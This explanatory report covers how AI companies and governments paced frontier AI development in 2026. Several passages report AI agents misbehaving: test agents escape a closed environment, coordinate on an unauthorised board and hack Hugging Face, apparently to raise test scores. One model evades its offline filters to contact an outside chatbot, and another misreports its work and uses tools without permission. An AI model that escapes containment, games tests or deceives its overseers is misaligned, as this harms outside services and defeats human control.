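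Anthropic openly gave competition as its reason for weakening a safety commitment. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, it wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Companies rarely say in writing that rivals led them to weaken a safety rule, but blaming rivals is a convenient way to justify dropping a burdensome promise. Anthropic's explanation is therefore stronger evidence that competition mattered than that it was the only reason.

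If every developer adopted the new conditions, only the leading company would ever have to pause, and only until another company overtook it. When the leading companies are a few months apart, the pause could last a few months.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company now had "no commitments, only statements of intent", though he thought this was better than pretending that self-government was working. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which defends the change, argues that AI changes quickly and that rigid promises can bind a company to measures that turn out not to improve safety. The physicist Max Tegmark, who has long campaigned for regulation, said the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed earlier to turn their voluntary commitments into law, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

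In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a pause that it would join only if the other leading developers verifiably paused too. According to an analysis from Fudan University, both the United States and China would have to take part. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* pointed out that the proposal came three days after the company filed to go public. Investors had little reason to object, because the proposal would not constrain Anthropic until every rival agreed.

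### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, in what it believed was a closed environment. The agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services (Fortune, 2026). METR later found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

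Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Redwood Research, another outside group that examined the incident, thought the agents were pursuing higher test scores rather than a longer-term scheme. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but the escape cast doubt on tests of other models too, because developers rely on closed environments to test dangerous abilities safely.

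On 18 August 2026, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this part of post-training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

The urgency had also grown on 7 August, when OpenAI decided that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework. A model at that level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI said its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

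Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. But Anthropic had had incidents of its own, which it disclosed in July. In one, an outside evaluator's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. After the incidents, Anthropic had stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, which it revealed only on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

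Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. The company gave up the product improvements those engineers would otherwise have made.

Neither company stopped releasing models. Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on sale the same day it disclosed its training pause. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, less than four weeks after announcing that it would slow the model's release. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the new model was so popular that OpenAI temporarily closed its $200 subscription to new customers to save computing capacity. So the August slowdown doesn't seem to have driven customers away. Pausing training also frees machines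 to serve customers, so a company that is short of computing capacity gives up less by pausing.

Nolan observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more careful than each other, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. This resembles Amodei's "race to the top", except that competition for customers limits how cautious the companies can be.

### Nine hours in September

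On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on the pace of AI development and gave two reasons for changing his mind about it. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face agents had acted together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

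Amodei had thought earlier calls for a pause were premature. In his view, the models of 2023 were too weak to sustain a deception or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling powerful AI. He thought current models were worth studying and believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators in every company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and the plan did not require it to delay any model.

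Musk had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, but he replied within about an hour, writing "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis followed at 7 p.m., saying that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz counted nine hours from the essay to the last endorsement.

Altman had already talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Earlier that month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called the idea of racing forward at all costs "absurd", in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Pachocki also said the best argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly was that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI.

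Executives could endorse all of Amodei's essay without immediately changing anything at their companies. He wanted governments to make other companies accept embedded evaluators, and the remaining steps depended on agreements that did not yet exist.

### What the companies did next

OpenAI acted first, pausing training after another failure. On 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it offline and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system OpenAI had described in August raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

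OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. It said it would resume after checking its repairs and attacking its own defences again. It would not continue training the model that had escaped, and would start a new run instead.

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was also more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

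This is one of the clearest known cases of a developer giving up a finished model, but safety and sales were not entirely opposed. Businesses don't want an assistant that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions. Customers would notice these faults, and the market punishes them more reliably than it punishes a small risk of catastrophe. The timing also suited OpenAI. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company spoke the day before Altman was to address its developer conference and AI executives were to meet President Trump.

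OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after cancelling its predecessor. The cancelled model was due in October, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer for an upgrade. The cancellation therefore affected one release date much more than it affected OpenAI's competitive position.

In October Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals for pacing that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would find it hard to pace the technology, and even harder to get every frontier developer to agree on how to do it. Musk and Hassabis are not known to have delayed or withheld a model because of the essay.

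### Anthropic's November measures

Eleven weeks after the essay, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its own next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei presented the delay as one of several first steps towards the rules he wanted for the whole industry. He said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay will last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026).

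The company also moved more than 100 technical employees off the teams that make its models more capable and onto alignment and other projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). This may matter more than the dates, because it leaves fewer people to make up the lost time by planning a better training run.

Anthropic has halted the general release of new frontier models and says the halt will last until its filters against misuse improve. This may have little effect at first. The company had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks before the announcement, and at its recent pace the next model would have been due between mid-January and the beginning of February. The halt will delay a release only if it lasts beyond then. It does not affect models already on sale.

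The 14-day wait applies only to capabilities research, so staff can use a new model for safety research in the meantime. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and can end it.

Weeks before the announcement, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. A company can slow down from that pace and still be improving its models faster than when it first promised to be careful.

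Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, though not necessarily because of the delay. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

### Was it enough?

In September David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Both have since done so to some degree, before any law required it. This is evidence against his suggestion that the calls might be only an attempt to get rules that favoured the companies making them, but not proof, because a company might accept a small disadvantage now to influence a much more important law later.

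Amodei's September essay partly explains why the companies did not go further alone. He argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and in November he said that lead was rarely more than six to twelve months. He also warned that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law, and the calls for pacing have already helped provoke an antitrust suit. Despite these obstacles, a single company can still delay by a few weeks, as Anthropic has done.

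When Anthropic announced its measures, Gangwar (2026) asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether anyone else would do the same. That day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far the most powerful AI should exceed human abilities. They also defended competition, which they said drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

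Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, welcomed the summer pauses but wanted pacing to be "predictable" and "verifiable" rather than ad hoc. Rivals are more likely to match a delay if they know when it will begin and end and can check that it is real. Helen Toner, who sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, saw less need for a fixed length. She described pacing as giving developers enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard. The two views are compatible as long as someone outside the company can check whether it has met that standard.

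Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier so that others will copy its safety practices. He thinks this also leads others to race, and that the practices they copy are far from adequate. Amodei anticipates this objection and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes has, but says that at other times it has not.

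### Decisions that stay out of sight

Cautious decisions outnumber hasty ones in this record, but that may only be because companies are more willing to disclose them. The public learned of nearly every delay because a company chose to describe it, but learned of the shortened tests at OpenAI because people talked to a reporter. Leaks tend to involve dramatic cases, so a team that lost three days of testing is unlikely to appear in a newspaper.

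Companies also give their own accounts of their motives, and a single pause can have several. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI needed to repair its systems, reassure customers and regulators, and keep its staff. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause. He expected market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment inside the company to determine how long and how strong such efforts would be.

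Nobody can observe when OpenAI would have released o3 if Google had not been competing with it. Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing how long a developer tests similar models when a rival has just released one and when no rival has. They would need to know when testing of each model began and its original planned release date, which developers do not routinely publish.

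## What governments have done to limit the pace

Developers chose nearly all of their pauses and delays themselves. Governments have mostly written disclosure rules, which make a developer report its tests, risks and accidents but leave it free to train and release when it likes. A speed rule, by contrast, makes the developer wait or lets an official order it to. US officials moved two release dates in June 2026, both times without using a law written for AI.

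| Measure | Trigger | What it asks for | Enforcer and largest penalty | Did a date move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Officials' fear of misuse by foreigners | A licence before any foreign national uses the two models | US Commerce Department; heavy fines, 20 years in prison | Yes, two models went off sale for 19 days |
| Request to OpenAI, June 2026 | Officials' concern about GPT-5.6 | A launch limited to a few partners | None | Yes, by about 12 days |
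| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Hacking ability above a secret threshold | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | None | None known |
| California's SB 53 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Published safety plans, release reports, incident reports | State attorney general; $1 million per violation | None known |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Much the same, with faster incident reports | State attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force |
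| EU AI Act, strictest duties for general-purpose models | Normally, training with more than 10²⁵ operations | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | European Commission; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None known |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | A company's signature | Internal controls, outside evaluators, board oversight | None | None known |
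| Paris Call, November 2026 | A signature | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts | None | None known |

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses sensitive exports, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models. These were Claude Fable 5, which had gone on general sale three days earlier, and Mythos 5, a version for selected users with fewer safeguards. Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that the administration feared hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safeguards.

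Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export. The order therefore covered foreign customers in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic cut off everyone on the day the order arrived instead of trying to sort its users by nationality, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

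Amodei had reportedly resisted government requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, but his company obeyed an enforceable order within hours. This is the closest recorded case to a direct comparison between voluntary and binding limits.

The government restored access in stages. In late June it let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) quotes the letter. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release, and offered to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

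The order changed when customers could use the models, but it did not forbid training. It might have slowed research a little by keeping foreign staff from using the newest models. The commercial damage was small, since Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter that contained most of the ban, and its older models stayed on sale.

Export law may also be less effective next time. It gives officials power over foreigners' access, and the June order became a general ban only because Anthropic chose to shut off Americans too. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers advised developers to consider checking users' nationality. A developer that did so could keep selling to Americans under the same order.

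Investors' interests helped the government in this case, because a developer that needs shareholders' money has a strong reason to settle with anyone who can stop its revenue. Anthropic had recently filed to go public, and Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the share sale. The risk that officials might switch off the company's models at any time could also have obstructed it.

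Anthropic did not dispute that governments should have such a power. In a statement quoted in XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company said it wanted officials to use the power through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### A voluntary order with a threat behind it

Ten days before the ban, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on the security of advanced AI. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), he had rejected an earlier version on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. The signed order gives the government 30 days to examine a model, down from a reported 90 in the earlier version.

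The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers, using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". That period comes before the first limited release outside the company, which may be well before the public launch. The order expressly states that it does not require licensing. Commentators at Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have required it unless a statute gave it the authority.

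The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several possible gaps in the order: a major developer might decline to take part, the definition might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the danger. Even so, the order could affect planned release dates that outsiders never see. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days when they plan a release.

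OpenAI was the next developer to change its plans. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. No official had ordered OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen a rival lose its two best models. The White House cleared a broad release 12 days later, on 8 July. Adam Conner gives these dates in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) and argues that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only.

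OpenAI said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, criticised the lack of preparation and expertise behind these decisions, calling the result an "almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS repeated.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but has not published it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines a president who counts the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. The James Madison Institute, which prefers voluntary testing,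 likewise warns that a regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

"De facto licensing" describes the events of June well, but it is less clear whether it describes the months since. None of the later releases, from GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2, is known to have waited for government approval, though a secret system could delay a model without outsiders knowing.

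### Disclosure laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to release a report with each new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The public rarely hears about how developers use their models internally, but developers must send the state summaries of the risks from that use.

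The law's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer that cared only about money would not delay a launch to avoid it. The law's effect depends more on embarrassment and on what other people do with the information than on the fine.

SB 53 also makes large developers follow the frameworks they publish, so the attorney general can enforce promises that a company would otherwise be free to break. But each company decides what to promise. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so it broke no rule when it removed its promise to pause from that policy eight weeks after the law took effect.

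New York nearly passed a law limiting the pace of AI releases. The RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed in December to sign it if legislators rewrote it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a similar ban, in 2024.

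### Europe's stronger powers

The EU's AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world that offer general-purpose models in the EU. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

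Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines for breaches of these duties. If Anthropic's 2026 revenue is $50 billion to $58 billion, its maximum fine in 2027 would be about $1.5 billion to $1.7 billion. That is much more than California can impose, but less than the estimated cost to the company of a six-week delay, which is at least $2.6 billion in one quarter. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and this power may matter more than fines. It is not known to have used this power against a frontier model.

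The Act's duties for "high-risk" AI cover particular uses, such as choosing job applicants, and have little direct effect on how fast frontier developers train models. An EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most such uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The Commission's explanation for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

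Rules written for other purposes have sometimes delayed releases. In 2023 an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. In China, a company needs official clearance before it offers a chatbot to the public, and the checks are largely about political content. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone at the end of August 2023, after more than five months of limited access. Neither country's rules stopped anyone from training a better model during these delays.

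### Signed promises

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

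The accord does not call for anyone to slow down. Its vague mention of future "laws or regulations" allowed people with opposite aims to welcome it. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the signing, so the accord's terms can't have compelled that decision.

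The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported that the call set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Because it leaves out the two leading countries and two of the main developers, it also gives its signatories little assurance about what their rivals are doing.

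### Limiting the chips

Controls on chips work earlier than rules on release because they limit how much computing power a developer has for training. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers got round the restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

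This may be the strongest limit any government has put on the pace of AI development, although it applies only to foreign competitors. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this computing entirely. The forecast comes from a company with a stake in the rule, and the rule has not yet delayed any release.

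Chip controls could also make a US slowdown more acceptable, because US developers would have less reason to fear losing their lead. Amodei wants tighter controls alongside the safety rules he proposes. Mowshowitz lists three bills before Congress that Amodei supports: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The bills would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company would gain from them whether or not it slows down.

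A government could also limit its own developers by capping the computing used in a single training run. No US law does this, and the Chicago race model suggests a cap could backfire if only a few firms are competing.

### Proposals for direct limits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. To ban a technology before it exists, legislators have to describe its early signs, and a description broad enough to prevent the technology may also cover ordinary products. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement,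 as a priority for the next Congress.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants Congress to set conditions under which development could continue. His five principles, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*, a newsletter post, would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- A developer would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
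- The government, or private testers with a government licence, would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Every developer would admit embedded evaluators, modelled on the supervisors who work inside banks.
- A developer would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- A developer could not train or deploy a model above certain levels of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

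The first and third principles mainly produce information, while the others can stop or delay a company. The second and fifth would base the delay on what a model can do and how well the developer controls it. The fourth sets a fixed delay, which Amodei suggests should be 60 to 90 days.

A 90-day wait would be long for this industry, since Anthropic now replaces its main public model in less time than that. A developer might finish its next model before it could use the current one to help. Its researchers would have to rely on an older model, though they could still make progress with it.

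The rule would be hard to write. A model gains abilities throughout training, so the law would have to define when training ends, or a developer could use an unfinished version. It would also have to define "significantly more capable". Amodei's version exempts safety research, which often uses the same code and methods as capabilities research. An embedded evaluator could check how staff were using a model, so the fourth principle depends heavily on the third.

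Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, interprets the difference as a sign of pressure from investors who want new models quickly, though Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment that may grow longer. The race models predict the same pattern even without investor pressure, because a law would slow Anthropic's rivals too. Google DeepMind had just shown what a rival might gain by not waiting. The day before Amodei's essay, it credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent advance, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

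### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

A joint slowdown looks like a cartel to a competition lawyer. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to limit output is a standard example. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to release nothing for three months, their customers would lose the better models and lower prices that competition might have brought. In a criminal case, a company can face a fine of $100 million or more, and an executive can face up to ten years in prison. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

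Under US antitrust law, a safety motive is a weak defence for an agreement to limit competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against it, holding that competitors can't justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. If competition does cause harm, Congress has to decide what to do about it. AI developers who agreed to slow down for safety would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

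Regulators have also acted against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Unlike those agreements, which harmed the public, a pause in AI might protect it. But EU law explicitly forbids agreements that limit "technical development", and developers would have to prove that an exception applied.

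Under these laws, each developer may still decide on its own to wait, even if it hopes that others will follow. Developers may also lobby together for a law that slows them all, because US law protects joint petitions to the government. Sharing information about dangerous incidents carries much less legal risk than agreeing on launch dates.

A government could solve the antitrust problem most simply by imposing the limit itself, since companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with one another. Congress could also exempt a narrow class of safety agreements. The Defense Production Act already allows competitors to cooperate under government supervision for national defence and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Justice Department could, with less effort, tell developers in a letter that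 it does not intend to challenge a particular plan, but this would not prevent a state or a customer from suing.

An exemption would need close supervision, because developers may also want a joint slowdown for commercial reasons. If an official approved the start date, the end date and the planned safety work, it could be harder for developers to use safety as an excuse for higher prices.

### Campaign money and the argument about China

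Investors and developers also try to influence who writes the rules. Leading the Future, a political fund that began in August 2025, raised about $125 million that year. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI investments, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The fund supports one national set of rules in place of differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own funds to influence state elections.

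Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation weakens any claim that the whole industry opposes regulation, but it also means voters hear from AI developers on both sides.

Campaigning is cheap for these companies. By the highest estimate, a six-week delay could cost Anthropic in a quarter about 30 times the $125 million, so a fund with even a small chance of preventing a mandatory delay could be a good investment. It is unclear whether the money works, because legislators who receive it may have opposed regulation already. Bores's law passed, though in a weaker form.

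Much of the lobbying concerns federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered his advisers to work with Congress on a uniform policy of this kind (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A bipartisan draft bill would temporarily block certain state AI laws, and the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026). Preemption would have little effect on the pace of development now, because the state laws are about disclosure, but it could stop a state from adopting the kind of release ban that New York dropped.

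Opponents of limits most often cite competition with China. RANE's analysts wrote that the June restrictions threatened to slow US innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. The argument is effective because it turns a company's commercial interest in speed into a national interest, and because no single country can fully answer it by regulating its own developers. Amodei replies, and Mowshowitz agrees, that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Legislators have to vote without knowing whether China would catch up during a slowdown, which is partly a factual question.

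The United States and China have begun some cooperation on AI incidents. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting them. Each government could use it to warn the other about an accident like the break-in at Hugging Face, but it doesn't slow AI development.

Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift after the November elections and reports growing calls for new restrictions on AI development.

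### Who should write the rules?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks and Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, both suspect Anthropic of seeking this. Sacks fears strict rules that would protect the leading companies from competitors, while Karpf fears weak ones that would let those companies regulate themselves.

Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes. But he objects that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to make others adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. Karpf would prefer the government to enforce existing law more aggressively. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who has argued that the agency could do more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

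Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because the government sends them and can impose severe fines, and neither is true of a voluntary arrangement. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so he expects poorly paid evaluators to apply for jobs at the company they are assessing. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is understaffed and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there.

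Amodei had anticipated some of this, acknowledging in his September essay that Anthropic's support for regulation "gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". His November proposals go further towards answering Karpf, who wrote before they appeared. Under them, the government or licensed testers would test companies' models, including Anthropic's, and could block them. Amodei also takes two positions that a company trying to capture its regulator would normally oppose. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws, and he says that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from claims for damages.

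Sacks's version of the charge is harder to dismiss. The rules would apply only near the frontier, so they would spare small startups but cover any company that came close to catching up with Anthropic. A fixed wait could help keep the leading companies in their current order. But the leader would lose the most from a rule that kept its best model out of its own research. A rule can serve the public and also favour the company that proposed it, so legislators need to judge its terms separately from Amodei's motives.

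Banking offers a partial answer to Karpf's question about pay. Many US bank examiners work for a federal agency that charges fees to the banks it supervises. AI developers could fund evaluators in the same way without choosing them or setting their salaries. The government would still struggle to match what developers pay, so it might also need to make evaluators wait before joining a company they had assessed.

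## What lawsuits and insurance have changed

A developer that causes harm through carelessness, a defective product or false claims about safety may have to pay for it, even if there is no law about AI. This liability could slow developers because they would weigh the cost of a possible lawsuit when deciding whether to release a model.

Suppose waiting costs a developer C, and an accident would cost it L in damages. Waiting saves money on average if it lowers the probability of the accident by more than C/L. A six-week delay would cost Anthropic $2.6 billion, on the low estimate. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion to settle claims that its platforms harmed young people, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). If a developer feared a bill of that size, six weeks of extra testing would have to cut the risk by more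 than 14 percentage points to be worth the cost. A parental control that cost $50 million to build would have to cut it by only 0.3 points. Liability is therefore likely to change product design well before it changes release dates.

An insurer can add to this pressure by charging more for a risky launch or refusing to cover it. Lawsuits can also expose how a company made its decisions. Before a US trial, each side must hand over relevant documents in a stage called discovery, and plaintiffs can learn from them when testing began and who asked for more time.

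### One week to test GPT-4o

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son, and that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week to launch the model he used, GPT-4o, before Google's next release. Seven more suits followed on one day in November 2025, four of them over suicides. By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

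The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, alleges that OpenAI learned in early 2024 of Google's plans for that spring and moved its own launch to a day ahead of Google. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman allegedly overruled them. One employee recalled that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

Florida's complaint takes most of this from press reports, some of them two years old, so it adds little new evidence about the testing. OpenAI told the *Washington Post* in 2024 that it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team that assessed catastrophic risks conceded the process had been "squeezed".

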